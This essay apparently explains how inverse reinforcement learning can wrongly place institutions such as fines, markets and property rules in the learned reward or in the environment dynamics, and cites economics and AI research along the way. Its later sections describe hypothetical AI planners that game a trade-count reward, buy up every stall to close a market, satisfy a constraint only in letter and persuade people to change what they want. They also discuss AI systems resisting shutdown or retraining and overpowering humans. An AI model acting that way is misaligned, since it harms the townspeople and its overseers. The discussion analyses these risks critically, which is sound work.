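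The reason a government changes a rule can also affect behaviour. Suppose that all of the town's shoppers are deterred only by the fine, until a campaign against theft gives them a dislike of 2. The council responds by halving the fine. Theft is 11.4% both before the campaign and after the cut, because the new dislike exactly replaces the lost deterrent. A modeller who knew about the fine but not the campaign would conclude that the fine has no effect and that shoppers have a dislike of 4. The model would then predict that ending enforcement would not increase theft, but theft would rise to 48.8%.

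The best protection is a randomly assigned comparison group, as in the day-care study. Without random assignment, a modeller can compare the town with similar towns that kept their fines, and check that theft followed the same trend in all of them before the reform.

If the fine for theft is 8 in one town and 4 in the town across the border, shoppers who intend to steal have a reason to walk to the second. If they do, theft moves from the strict town to the lenient one, and the difference between the towns exaggerates how much the fine deters any given person. Records that follow individuals across both towns would show who crosses to steal. Incomes, schools and habits may also differ across the border, so a single pair of towns is weak evidence.

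Migrants have usually chosen to move, or someone has chosen them. Suppose that half of the people in a strict town fear only the fine and half have a dislike of stealing of strength 4. If everyone moved to a town without enforcement and understood the new rules, they would take bread on 49.5% of visits. If instead an employer there accepts only people with good references, and four-fifths of those who pass dislike stealing, the migrants take bread on 26.6% of visits. A modeller who treated them as typical would overestimate how many of the home town's people dislike stealing. The migrants' earlier records wouldn't reveal the selection, because both kinds of shopper behave identically at home.

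Migrants also bring beliefs with them. Like the New York diplomats, they may break more rules the longer they stay, either because their attitudes change or because they learn that nobody is checking. Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking new arrivals how likely they think they are to be fined.

### Estimating wants and beliefs together

A modeller who suspects that people misjudge enforcement can estimate their beliefs along with their wants. Herman and colleagues give each its own parameters: $\theta_R$ for the reward, $\theta_A$ for the dynamics the agent believes in, and $\theta_P$ for the real dynamics. They then choose the parameters that make the records most probable, by maximising

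$$\sum \Big[\ln \pi(a|s;\,\theta_R,\theta_A) + \ln P(s'|s,a;\,\theta_P)\Big]$$

The first term measures how well the model predicts people's actions, and the second how well it predicts what happened next. The real dynamics appear only in the second term. Unless the modeller links $\theta_A$ to $\theta_P$, even a thousand recorded fines give no information about what shoppers believe, and the model can still fit their actions equally well with more fear and less dislike, or the reverse.

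If the modeller assumes that beliefs are correct, the two sets of dynamics become one, and evidence flows in both directions. Herman and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an expert's behaviour can then reveal parts of the dynamics that never appear in the records. In simulated tasks, their method estimated rewards and dynamics more accurately and from less data than the alternatives. At a bread stall, though, it could treat customers' honesty as evidence that the police are active. (The application to the stall is an inference.)

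Wei and colleagues make the link adjustable. In place of the two terms above, they maximise

$$\sum \Big[\ln \pi(a|s) + \lambda \ln \hat P(s'|s,a)\Big]$$

where $\hat P$ is the dynamics the agent believes in. The modeller chooses $\lambda$, which expresses how accurate those beliefs are likely to be. (It has nothing to do with the multiplier $\lambda$ in constrained decision processes.) At zero, beliefs are free to take any value that helps explain behaviour. At a very high value, they have to match the recorded consequences.

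In another constructed example, the real chance of being caught is 25%. Over 1,000 visits the shopper takes 114 loaves and pays a fine for about a quarter of them. Her choices fix $8\hat q + d$ at 4. The modeller adds a mild prior that $d$ is near 0, with a standard deviation of 1.

| $\lambda$ | Believed chance of being caught | Dislike of taking | Predicted theft without enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
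| 0.01 | 48% | 0.13 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 0.86 | 75% |
| 1 | 28% | 1.80 | 54% |

With $\lambda$ at 1, the modeller treats the shopper as if she had learned from all 114 thefts. She must then know the real risk fairly well, so a dislike of stealing has to explain the rest of her honesty. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the modeller treats her as if she had learned from only about one theft. She can then greatly overestimate the risk, which explains her honesty with almost no dislike of stealing. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1 therefore moves the property rule from her beliefs to her reward, even though the records are the same.

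A modeller could choose $\lambda$ by thinking about how people learn. A regular thief sees what happens to thieves, while an honest customer may have heard only rumours, which is a reason to set $\lambda$ lower for the customer. It would be better to have records of visits under two different fines, because the shopper's response to the change then determines $\hat q$ and the choice of $\lambda$ matters little.

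### Reading wants from the state of the world

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that even when there is no record of people's behaviour, the state in which they have left the world is evidence of what they want. For example, a robot enters a room where Alice has lived for some time and sees an intact vase in a spot where it would be easy to knock over. If Alice didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot should avoid breaking it even though nobody mentioned it.

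Their algorithm considers every past that could have led to the present state and looks for the reward that makes that state most probable:

$$p(s_0|\theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past}\,|\,\theta)$$

Here $s_0$ is the state the robot finds and $\theta$ describes Alice's reward. The method assumes that she follows the softmax rule, that the robot knows the dynamics, and that the designers have chosen the features she might care about. In small grid worlds, the robot learned to walk round the vase. When it found a basket holding two apples, it learned to pick more. It ignored the position of a toy train, which moved by itself and so gave no evidence about Alice's reward.

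*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains the method more plainly, in terms of effort. Most rewards would not lead Alice to protect a vase, so an intact vase is evidence that she values it. Dust would gather on the vase under almost any reward and is therefore little evidence of what she values.

Markets take effort to maintain. Traders put up stalls, inspectors check the scales and someone sweeps the square. If the robot's model leaves out what the market does for people, all of this effort will look like love of markets. (The application is an inference, since neither source discusses institutions.)

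Suppose that a town pays 1 each week to keep its market going, and that if the market lapses once, it is gone for good. Suppose also that the town chooses by the softmax rule without looking ahead. The robot finds the market still running after 20 weeks. If the town gets nothing from the market, the probability of it lasting that long is about four in a trillion. If a running market is worth 3 a week, the probability is about 8%. The robot concludes that the market is worth something like 3, which is correct, but it can't tell whether people want the market or the cheaper bread it brings. If the modeller includes the market's effect on bread prices in the dynamics, the town's desire for cheaper bread can fully explain the payments, without any reward for the market itself.

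One of the grid worlds contains the same ambiguity. Alice had used a battery to keep the toy train running, and the algorithm inferred both that she wanted the train to run and that she disliked having batteries, because the two explanations are nearly indistinguishable. Similarly, a robot that sees an empty town treasury and a busy market might infer that the town dislikes having money.

The method also misses rules that nobody was tempted to break. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, the algorithm learned nothing about it, and the robot walked through it. When the researchers had the algorithm consider every place Alice might have started from, the robot avoided the vase, because some routes from those places passed it. Similarly, an institution's survival is poor evidence that anyone values it if people could not have abolished it, as when a royal charter forbids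 closing a market.

The assumed length of the past also matters. If the robot thinks Alice has lived there longer than she has, it still tends to learn what to leave alone, but it underestimates what she was trying to achieve, because two apples are a small harvest for 100 steps. Some things people want don't come from human effort. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which their method would ignore. Prices are harder to classify, because they result from human action but nobody chose them.

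*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), a follow-up, extends the method to simulated robots by working backwards from the observed state, and gets fairly good performance from a small number of states. It also concedes that the state of the world can't completely replace other information about the reward. For a market, it would be useful to also observe whether people keep up the stalls once they can get the same bread at the same price elsewhere.

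### Asking people

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats many kinds of human feedback, including the state of the world, as choices that carry information about a reward. A modeller can treat answers to questions in the same way and combine them with records of behaviour. Three questions would be useful at the bread stall:

- If someone takes a loaf without paying, how likely are they to be caught?
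- Would you take one if nobody could ever find out?
- If the baker put out yesterday's bread with a sign saying "free", would you take that?

The first question is about beliefs, and shoppers have little reason to lie in answering it. They may be tempted to answer the second in a way that flatters them. Answers to the third separate respect for the baker's ownership from a habit of never leaving without paying, which purchase data alone can't do.

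An inexact answer can still help. Suppose a shopper puts her chance of being caught at 25%, and the modeller trusts this to within 10 percentage points. Fear of the fine then accounts for 1.2 to 2.8 of the total deterrent of 4. The modeller can predict that she would take bread on 30% to 68% of visits if enforcement ended, a narrower range than the 11.4% to 87.6% predicted without knowing anything about her beliefs.

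But modellers shouldn't take answers too literally. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* notes that people reward or punish a robot based on how it performs relative to their expectations, not on a fixed scale. Someone who calls a price of 3 unfair may be comparing it with last week's price of 2. People can also mispredict their own behaviour, as the online survey about day-care fines seemed to show.

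### Reporting a range

When no data separate the models, the modeller can still narrow the range of possible outcomes. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, consider every set of payoffs that fits the observed behaviour and satisfies some mild assumptions, whereas modellers usually set some payoffs to zero and report one answer. They then compute the lowest and highest values of the outcome across these sets. The true value lies between the two if the assumptions hold. The modeller can also add assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows the range.

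They demonstrate this with a simulated firm that can enter or leave a market. A subsidy that cuts its entry cost by 20% reduces the share of time it spends in the market by 6.4 percentage points, because cheaper re-entry leads it to leave more often. An economist who knows the firm's variable profits, and assumes only that staying out is worth nothing and that fixed and entry costs aren't negative, can place the fall between 0 and 12.4 points. If the economist also assumes that entering costs at least one period's profit, that entry pays off on average in the long run, and that profits are no lower when demand is high, the fall is at least 3.4 points. The assumption about one period's profit narrows the range of possible payoffs the most. Under all these assumptions, the common choice of a zero scrap value is also inconsistent with the data.

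Kalouptsidi and colleagues then revisit Das, Roberts and Tybout's (2007) study of export subsidies, using the same data on 64 Colombian fabric producers from 1981 to 1991. The table shows the extra export revenue for each peso the government spends.

| Assumptions | Subsidy on export revenue | Subsidy on fixed costs | Subsidy on entry costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs aren't negative | 15.1 | 11.6 to 17.1 | 6.1 to 13.2 |
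| Also, entry is costly but pays off on average, and profits rise with demand | 15.1 | 11.7 to 13.3 | 7.9 to 12.9 |
| Also, the scrap value is the same in all conditions | 15.1 | 11.9 to 12.6 | 8.9 to 9.4 |

The revenue subsidy has a single estimate because it adds a known amount to a known quantity. The original study ranked it first, the fixed-cost subsidy second and the entry subsidy last. Under the weakest assumptions, the fixed-cost subsidy might be the best of the three. Under the second set, the revenue subsidy ranks first but the order of the other two is undetermined. Only the last set reproduces the full ranking. Even in that row, sampling error leaves the order of the fixed-cost and entry subsidies uncertain, since their 90% confidence intervals are 11.0 to 13.7 and 5.0 to 13.6.

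The same approach can test the discount factor, which modellers often assume without comment. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) reports that most studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99, while studies that estimate it often find lower values. The paper examines crop choices in one Iowa county from 2012 to 2023. Assuming only that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability, it finds that the discount factor must lie between 0.68 and 0.85 for farmers who planted corn after corn about 40% of the time. Setting it at 0.95 would overstate these farmers' foresight and give wrong estimates of their payoffs.

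At the bread stall, the range of predicted theft depends on the policy change. If enforcement ends, the models predict theft on 11.4% to 87.6% of visits, but if the fine halves, the range is only 11.4% to 48.8%. A modeller who can defend the assumption that shoppers think at least a quarter of thieves get caught can raise the lower limits to 48.8% and 26.0% respectively. The council may not need narrower ranges than these. If it would keep the fine whenever theft might exceed 20%, it can decide under that assumption, because both lower limits are above 20%.

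### Common errors and how to find them

The table lists errors that can put an institution in the wrong part of the model. Several errors can produce the same symptom, so a symptom is a warning rather than proof of a particular error.

| Error | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The dynamics leave out a penalty or benefit | People seem to like paying, and their tastes differ between towns with different rules | Fit the model under two sets of rules and see whether the "taste" moves with them |
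| The model counts a penalty in both the dynamics and the reward | Simulated customers steal much less than real ones | Simulate the present rules before changing any |
| The modeller assumes correct beliefs | Behaviour responds late to a reform, or people seem to enjoy stealing | Ask people what they expect, and follow their behaviour over time |
| A new rule has changed attitudes | Behaviour jumps after a small change, or doesn't return when the old rule does | Try a third level of the fine, then restore the first |
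| The reward includes the usefulness of money | Workers seem to enjoy work, or households to love cash | Find a case where work and pay, or cash and purchases, come apart |
| An arbitrary zero drives the answer | The predicted effect changes sign when a different payoff is set to zero | Report the range over all plausible values |
| The discount factor is wrong | Estimated payoffs are implausibly large or have the wrong sign | Refit with other values, or bound the factor from the data |
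| The model treats prices as fixed when many people respond | Predicted purchases exceed what sellers would supply | Add up everyone's predicted choices |
| The people observed are unusual | Movers differ from stayers before the move, or theft was already falling before the reform | Use random assignment or a comparison group |
| The model reads upkeep as love of the institution | People seem to value the market even when its products are left out of the account | See whether upkeep stops when the same benefits come from elsewhere |

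## What a value-learning AI would do to markets

A wrong model of a town's shoppers would give the town council a bad forecast, but it might lead an AI system with the power to reorganise the town's economy to close the market. This section describes what a capable planner would do if it maximised each version of a learned reward. The results are inferences from constructed numbers, since nobody has run such an experiment.

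Suppose a town's market yields consumption worth 100 units of reward a year, but running it reduces reward by 10 units because people spend time haggling, advertising and keeping accounts. An AI could instead work out what each household should have and deliver it, for a net yield of 97 units a year.

### Keeping or replacing the market

If the modeller has put the market entirely in the dynamics, the AI treats it as one way of producing consumption. It replaces the market because the alternative yields 97 and the market yields 90. That is the right decision unless people also place a value of more than 7 on choosing for themselves or running their own stalls.

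The modeller can represent the market's intrinsic value as a reward $w$ for each year in which the market operates. The AI then keeps the market if $90 + w > 97$, that is, if $w > 7$.

In practice the modeller would be unsure of $w$. Suppose the AI believes that it is 20 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. Keeping the market is worth $90 + 20p$ on average, so the AI keeps it when $p$ exceeds 0.35. At exactly 0.35, both options are worth 97. If the AI could learn the truth before deciding, it would keep a market that people value and get 110, or replace one that they don't and get 97:

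$$0.35 \times 110 + 0.65 \times 97 = 101.55$$

Learning the truth is therefore worth 4.55, and the AI should be willing to spend up to that much on surveys or trials. Learning it is worth less at any other $p$. At $p = 0.1$ it is worth only 1.3, because it would rarely change the decision.

Surveys and experiments suggest that people care about who gains from a price increase, but they give little evidence that people value the price mechanism itself. A careful modeller who follows this evidence will choose a low $p$, and the AI will then close the market to gain 7, or about 8%.

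### Decisions that can't be undone

The threshold of 0.35 applies to a single year. Now suppose that the AI plans ahead with a discount factor of 0.9 and will learn the true $w$ after one year. If nobody can rebuild the market once it has closed, replacing it now yields 97 every year, which is worth 970 in total. Keeping it yields $90 + 20p$ in the first year and the better of the two options in every later year, which is worth $97 + 13p$ a year on average:

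$$90 + 20p + 9\,(97 + 13p) = 963 + 137p$$

The AI now waits whenever $p$ is above 7/137, or about 5%. The table shows how the threshold depends on when the AI learns and whether it can reverse its decision.

| Can the AI restore the market? | When does it learn the true value? | Keeps the market for now if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | After a year, whatever it does | 35% |
| No | After a year, whatever it does | 5% |
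| Yes | After a year, but only if the market is still open | 5% |
| No | Never | 35% |

In the third row, the AI could restore the market but would never find out that it should, so a reversible decision calls for as much caution as an irreversible one. The last row shows that even when a decision is irreversible, the AI waits only if it expects to learn something. A planner that treats the modeller's best estimate of the reward as certain expects to learn nothing, so it doesn't wait.

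Alignment researchers have discussed whether caution would arise in less ambitious systems, which learn instrumental goals such as earning money without learning what people want the money for. A person stops wanting dollars when they no longer buy anything, but a system that has learned only that she wants dollars wouldn't account for this. If the dollar collapsed overnight, the system might sell her other possessions to get more dollars. To avoid this mistake, it would need to receive new data or recognise that it needed to ask.

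One participant hoped that an AI trying to help someone, but unsure what she wants, would preserve her options, because having options helps with almost any goal. Another doubted this, because judging which options are worth preserving requires knowing at least roughly what she would use them for. Neither knew of a mathematical theory that could settle the question. For money, modelling the institution as part of the environment dynamics helps, because the AI can recompute what a dollar is worth from what it buys.

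### A reward for trading

A reward for the market has to depend on something the AI can measure. Suppose the modeller left out what people gain from trade, and the fitting procedure attributed the missing gains to a liking for trade itself, worth 0.2 per trade. The town makes 100 trades a year, so the market appears to have an intrinsic value of 20 a year, and the AI keeps it.

But the AI can get more reward by splitting each trade into ten. A household that used to buy ten loaves in one purchase now makes ten purchases of one loaf each. The reward for trading rises from 20 to 200, but nobody eats more bread. People may even end up consuming much less. If the 100 original trades cost 10 in total, each trade costs 0.1, and 1,000 trades would cost 100, which is all of the town's consumption.

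| Arrangement | Consumption after costs | Reward for trading | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trades | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Direct allocation | 97 | 0 | 97 |
| 1,000 trades | 0 | 200 | 200 |

AI researchers call this specification gaming, meaning that a system meets the literal objective without achieving what its designers wanted. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites a list of known cases that Victoria Krakovna and colleagues have collected.

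Other ways of measuring the market have similar problems. If the reward depends on the value of goods traded, the AI can have two people sell the same loaf back and forth. If the reward is a flat 20 for having a market open, the AI can leave one stall open and allocate everything else directly. Potential shaping would prevent the repeated sales from earning extra reward, because the rewards it adds cancel out when a loaf returns to its original owner. But shaping leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, so it would give the AI no reason to keep the market.

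### Keeping the rules and using the gaps

If the modeller has stored the property rules as a hard constraint, the AI can't seize the bakers' stock and hand it out, but it can offer to buy their stalls. Direct allocation gains 7 a year, worth 70 at a discount factor of 0.9, so the AI can afford generous offers. Once it owns every stall, it can close the market without breaking the property rules.

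This can leave people worse off even though every sale was voluntary. Suppose the town really values its market at 20 a year. Each stallholder who sells weighs the price against his small share of that value and ignores what his neighbours lose. Many countries have competition laws partly because property and contract law allow one buyer to buy up a whole market. An AI that learned its constraints from the behaviour of ordinary shoppers would have little evidence of such laws, since none of them could have bought the whole market.

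If the modeller adds a constraint against closing the market, the AI might comply by opening it for only an hour before dawn. An AI constrained to treat the present property law as fixed may also refuse to help the townspeople change it.

### Whether a planner could match the market

The case for replacement depends on the assumption that direct allocation yields 97. Hayek (1945) gave the best-known reason for doubting this in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He allowed that designing a rational economic order would be simple if we had all the relevant information, including people's preferences, but argued that this information exists only in scattered pieces. Many of them are about a particular time and place, such as which lorry is about to make a journey half empty. On his account, no single mind ever has all the knowledge that rational allocation requires. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*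 (2026) emphasises that this is more than a practical complaint about inefficient planners.

Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without sharing it in full. In an example from *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, someone finds a valuable new use for tin. The price of tin rises, and other users economise on it without needing to know why it has become scarce.

The bread market with 100 households gives an idea of how much a planner would need to know. At a price of 5, the households that buy the 50 loaves would have paid 375 for them in total. Baking costs 125, so the gain is 250. If running the market costs a tenth of that, 225 remains. A planner without those costs could achieve the full 250 by sending the same 50 loaves to the same households. Each loaf that goes to the wrong household moves, on average, from someone who would pay 7.5 to someone who would pay 2.5, for a loss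 of 5. The planner therefore does better than the market only if it misplaces fewer than 5 of the 50 loaves. (The calculation is constructed.)

Hayek was taking part in the socialist calculation debate, which *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) summarises. Ludwig von Mises had argued in 1920 that without private ownership of the means of production, capital goods would have no genuine prices and so could not be allocated efficiently. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a central board could set the prices itself.

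Lange proposed that the board find those prices by trial and error. If it sets the price of bread at 4, households want 60 loaves and bakers supply 40. The board sees the shortage and raises the price until it reaches 5, without needing to know any household's preferences. This answers part of Hayek's objection, but it doesn't support the AI in the example, because Lange's households still choose what to buy and pay for it. The board relies on those choices, which direct allocation would remove.

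Later replies came from mathematics and computing. Leonid Kantorovich showed how to write production planning as an optimisation problem with constraints. The solution gives each resource a number that reflects its scarcity and works like a price, so a planner that already knows the technology and what people want can calculate prices without a market. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argued that modern computers are fast enough to plan an economy in detail. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, reviews this work and notes that faster computation does not solve other problems. People may distort what they report, their aims may conflict, and new products and methods change what is possible.

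### Whether AI changes the argument

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens Hayek's case because it can record knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads and can process far more information than a human manager. To work out the consequences, they model a firm, such as a café chain, with a headquarters and two local managers. Contracts can't cover everything, so each party puts in effort according to how much of the result it expects to keep. A manager who owns her café has something to fall back on if she and headquarters disagree, so she has more reason to learn about local tastes.

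The model produces two main results. If the cafés gain enough from coordination, headquarters should own them. A sufficient condition is

$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

where $\lambda$ is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together, and $\alpha$ is the share of that effort's value she could realise on her own. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, coordination has to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. The second result concerns local knowledge that the manager can't pass on. The café is then useless to headquarters without her, so owning it doesn't improve headquarters' incentives, while losing it weakens hers. The managers should therefore own the cafés, as Hayek would have expected. But if AI can record and copy what they know, the first result applies again.

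Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with this. They also discuss conditions that could still favour decentralisation. Their model is about who owns assets inside a firm, and such a firm would still buy flour and sell coffee at market prices. It gives a reason to expect larger islands of planning within a market, which is a much weaker claim than that an AI could do without the market. (The last point is an inference.)

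Acemoglu's *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (2023) is more sceptical. Markets have usually reacted to change and innovated better than central planners, and he argues that even benign centralisation has economic and political drawbacks. Hayek wrote that the knowledge he had in mind "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", and Acemoglu takes this to imply that even an all-powerful language model couldn't deal with it. He also questions whether markets will keep information decentralised once a few large companies control the leading AI systems.

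The main disagreement between them is over how much local knowledge a machine can record. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe a Walmart data centre in Arkansas that uses detailed sales records to learn things a local shopkeeper once knew better. But those records exist because customers choose among products at posted prices. The example shows that AI can learn a great deal from a market, but not how well it would do if the market no longer existed.

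Simulations are not yet conclusive. Fernández Salguero compared a computational planner, which observed demand with some error, with a simulated market in artificial economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms. He scored each system on eleven kinds of harm, including unmet needs, inequality and pollution. The planner appeared to do better, with an average loss of 0.102, about a third of the market's 0.307.

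He then explains why this result doesn't show that planning is superior. The planner used a table of what each industry needs from the others, while the market's firms did not. In one representative economy, 41% of sectors had no firm at all, so the market could hardly supply them. The program also set the planner's rights violations to zero by assumption. It modelled innovation only as a penalty, so neither system could invent anything. The study is more useful for listing what a fair comparison would need.

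The system in *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an AI that plans with markets as part of the environment dynamics. It simulates households, firms, banks and governments, whose joint actions determine the next state of the economy through markets and institutions. A language model used the simulation to try out tax policies before choosing one. In a simulated epidemic, GDP was 10.3% higher than when the language model chose directly. Without the epidemic, it was 8.9% higher.

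These gains are in simulated GDP, so they show that looking ahead helps when the simulation is right. The model's one-year forecasts of output, consumption and productive capital for 2024 were within 0.8% of the observed levels, but it had trouble with abrupt turning points such as the one in 2020. Replacing a market would be a bigger break with the past than that epidemic. The language model was also setting taxes within a market economy, a much easier task than running an economy without markets.

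### Losing the record of choices

A planner that abolishes a market also loses its main source of evidence about what people want. FEE, an American organisation that advocates free markets, points out that a consumer's preferences are generally unknown to others until she chooses one product over another. IRL depends on these choices. If the AI delivers a basket of goods to every household, it can observe what people throw away, but not what they would have bought instead.

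The AI's knowledge would then go out of date as tastes change, children grow up and new products become possible. Suppose direct allocation yields 97 in the first year and a little less each year after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, a decline of 0.78 a year would make it no better than the market overall, even though it starts 7 ahead. An AI that left this decline out of its dynamics would close the market and notice the loss only later, if at all, because its outdated reward would still assign the baskets high values.

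The AI could ask people what they want, but answers are less reliable when nothing depends on them. It could let people trade goods with their neighbours, or give everyone credits to spend at prices it adjusts. Each of these methods recovers some information by bringing back part of the market.

People may also know less about their own wants if they stop choosing. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which people who learn for their own purposes also add to a common stock of knowledge. In the model, AI agents reduce the incentive to learn, and in the worst case the common stock gradually disappears. The model isn't about planning, but someone who never compares two loaves could similarly fail to learn which she prefers. The AI would then learn less from her answers, even honest ones, than it once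 did from her purchases.

### Redistribution without abolishing the market

An AI might want to replace a market that leaves some people too poor. The second fundamental theorem of welfare economics gives economists a standard reason for thinking that this isn't necessary. An allocation is Pareto-efficient if no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem states that, under certain conditions, any such allocation can be reached through trade at market prices once the government has redistributed what people own at the start.

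Suppose two households like bread and cheese equally and prefer a balance of the two. (Each household's utility is the logarithm of its bread plus the logarithm of its cheese.) Ana's household owns 10 loaves and Ben's owns 10 cheeses. With both goods priced at 1, they trade until each has 5 of both. If an AI thinks Ana's household should have 7 of each, perhaps because it has more children, it can transfer 4 in spending power from Ben's household to Ana's and let them trade on their own. Ana's household then has 14 to spend and buys 7 of each good, while Ben's has 6 and buys 3 of each, which uses up all the bread and cheese.

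The usual proof is geometric and compares two sets of combinations of goods. The first contains every combination that would make someone better off than the target allocation and nobody worse off. The second contains every combination the economy can produce. If the target is efficient, these sets don't overlap. If both are also convex, meaning that a mixture of any two points in a set also belongs to it, a flat surface fits between them, and its slope gives the prices. Convexity can fail when production has large fixed costs. A bakery that needs an expensive oven before it can make a single loaf may be unable to cover its costs at the price the theorem requires.

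The theorem shows that trade can reach any efficient allocation, but it leaves out the cost of trading, which was the reason for replacing the market in the example. It therefore doesn't show that the AI should keep the market. The AI also has to choose the right transfers, which requires knowing something about what each household wants.

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, argues that the theorem needs more conditions in an economy with very advanced AI systems. His version lists seven, and says that the standard proof can guarantee the result only if all of them hold:

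- The prices that the geometric argument requires exist.
- A stable rule determines whose welfare counts, including whether any AI systems count.
- The law protects any rights that money can't replace.
- If an AI system's preferences vary with context, a stable rule determines which of them count.
- Nobody manipulates other people's preferences between the transfers and the trading.
- The rules cover AI systems that modify, copy or merge themselves.
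- Institutions can check that the outcome is the intended one and not an imitation of it.

The bread and cheese example illustrates the condition about manipulation. Suppose that after the transfer, an AI system persuades Ana's household to want only cheese. At the old prices Ana tries to buy 14 cheeses and Ben 3, but there are only 10. The transfer is no longer right for Ana, because the planner calculated it from her earlier preferences. A value-learning AI may have an incentive to persuade people in this way, since its reward is easier to satisfy if they come to want what is easy to provide.

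Perrier's result is purely theoretical and covers only the standard geometric proof. He accepts that another method might work where this one fails. Several of his conditions also apply to people, whose tastes vary with context and respond to advertising, but advanced AI would make these problems much larger.

### Relying on law instead of values

Inferring what people want from a market is hard, but AI systems may not need to do it. Robin Hanson argued in a 2009 essay, *Prefer Law to Values*, that people should care more about whether future robots obey a shared law than about whether they have the right values. Someone choosing a country to retire to would worry more about prices and crime than about how the inhabitants answered a values survey. Similarly, people could live well among machines far more capable than themselves if the machines respected their property.

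One reply grants that an AI that shared people's values would be better in principle. You gain a lot from trading with the world economy, and you would gain even more if everyone in it wanted above all to please you. However, outsiders can't easily check an AI's values, especially when it is cleverer than they are. They have the same trouble with companies. An inspector can find out whether a firm gives its workers legally required breaks, but can hardly judge whether its break policy is best by everyone's values. Rules are therefore more useful to people who didn't build the AI and have to trust those who did. But if an AI is so powerful that nobody else has a say, its values matter most.

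Salib and Goldstein develop the legal approach furthest. They propose giving sufficiently capable AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as companies can. Today an AI system is property. If its goals are slightly wrong, its owner has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the system has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

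Suppose that humans and AIs each get 3 if they leave each other alone. If one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack. But if the two sides can make enforceable contracts, such as trading computing time for medical research, they also gain from peace through trade. If each round of trade is worth 0.2 to each side, then at a discount factor of 0.9, continued trade is worth 2, which raises the value of peace to 5. Attacking a peaceful partner still yields 4, so neither side gains by attacking first.

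Trade doesn't remove the danger completely. With these numbers, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so the game is now a stag hunt, with a good equilibrium and a bad one. The argument also depends on how strong the AI is. Salib told Filan, in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, that the prisoner's dilemma applies only to systems that are strong enough to threaten people but not strong enough to win with little loss. If attacking were worth 6 to the AI, trade worth 2 wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

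Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked whether reputation could make new rights unnecessary, noting that people often trust a shop because it wants to keep its customers. Salib agreed that much of ordinary trade relies on reputation, but thought it works best in small communities and depends on law for larger dealings. An AI's owner can legally empty its account at any time, and a good reputation gives little protection against that.

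Salib and Goldstein's proposal works best if AIs still want something from people, such as their labour. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that property rights could protect people even after their labour has become worthless, because AIs that expropriated humans would have to worry that they could be expropriated next. For example, the rest of the United States could defeat Alaska and take its wealth of about $1 trillion, but he thinks it doesn't mainly because that would destroy everyone's trust in property. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), he says that AIs should have the right to earn wages, refuse work, make contracts and own anything a person can own. He also expects these rights to encourage companies to solve alignment, because only an aligned AI would choose to pay back the cost of training it.

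Assadi names three situations in which his argument would fail: one AI is so far ahead that it doesn't need anyone's cooperation, AIs coordinate so well that they don't need property rules, or AIs agree to respect property only among themselves. He considers the first unlikely, and puts the chance of a sudden software-driven leap in AI capability at 5–10%. The third is harder to dismiss, because slavery in the United States lasted for generations alongside secure property rights for white people. Assadi replies that most divisions between groups don't lead to war, and that denying AIs rights would make the line between humans and AIs more prominent.

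All these proposals treat the institution as part of the AI's environment dynamics. The AI respects property because it would otherwise be penalised, like the shopper who pays because she fears the fine. That shopper took bread on 87.6% of visits once enforcement had ended, and an AI too powerful to punish would be in the same position. Law also leaves open the gaps that the AI used when it bought up the stalls. The law can restrain an AI whose values nobody has been able to check, as long as others can enforce it. After that, the AI would follow the rules only if its reward or its constraints gave it a reason to.
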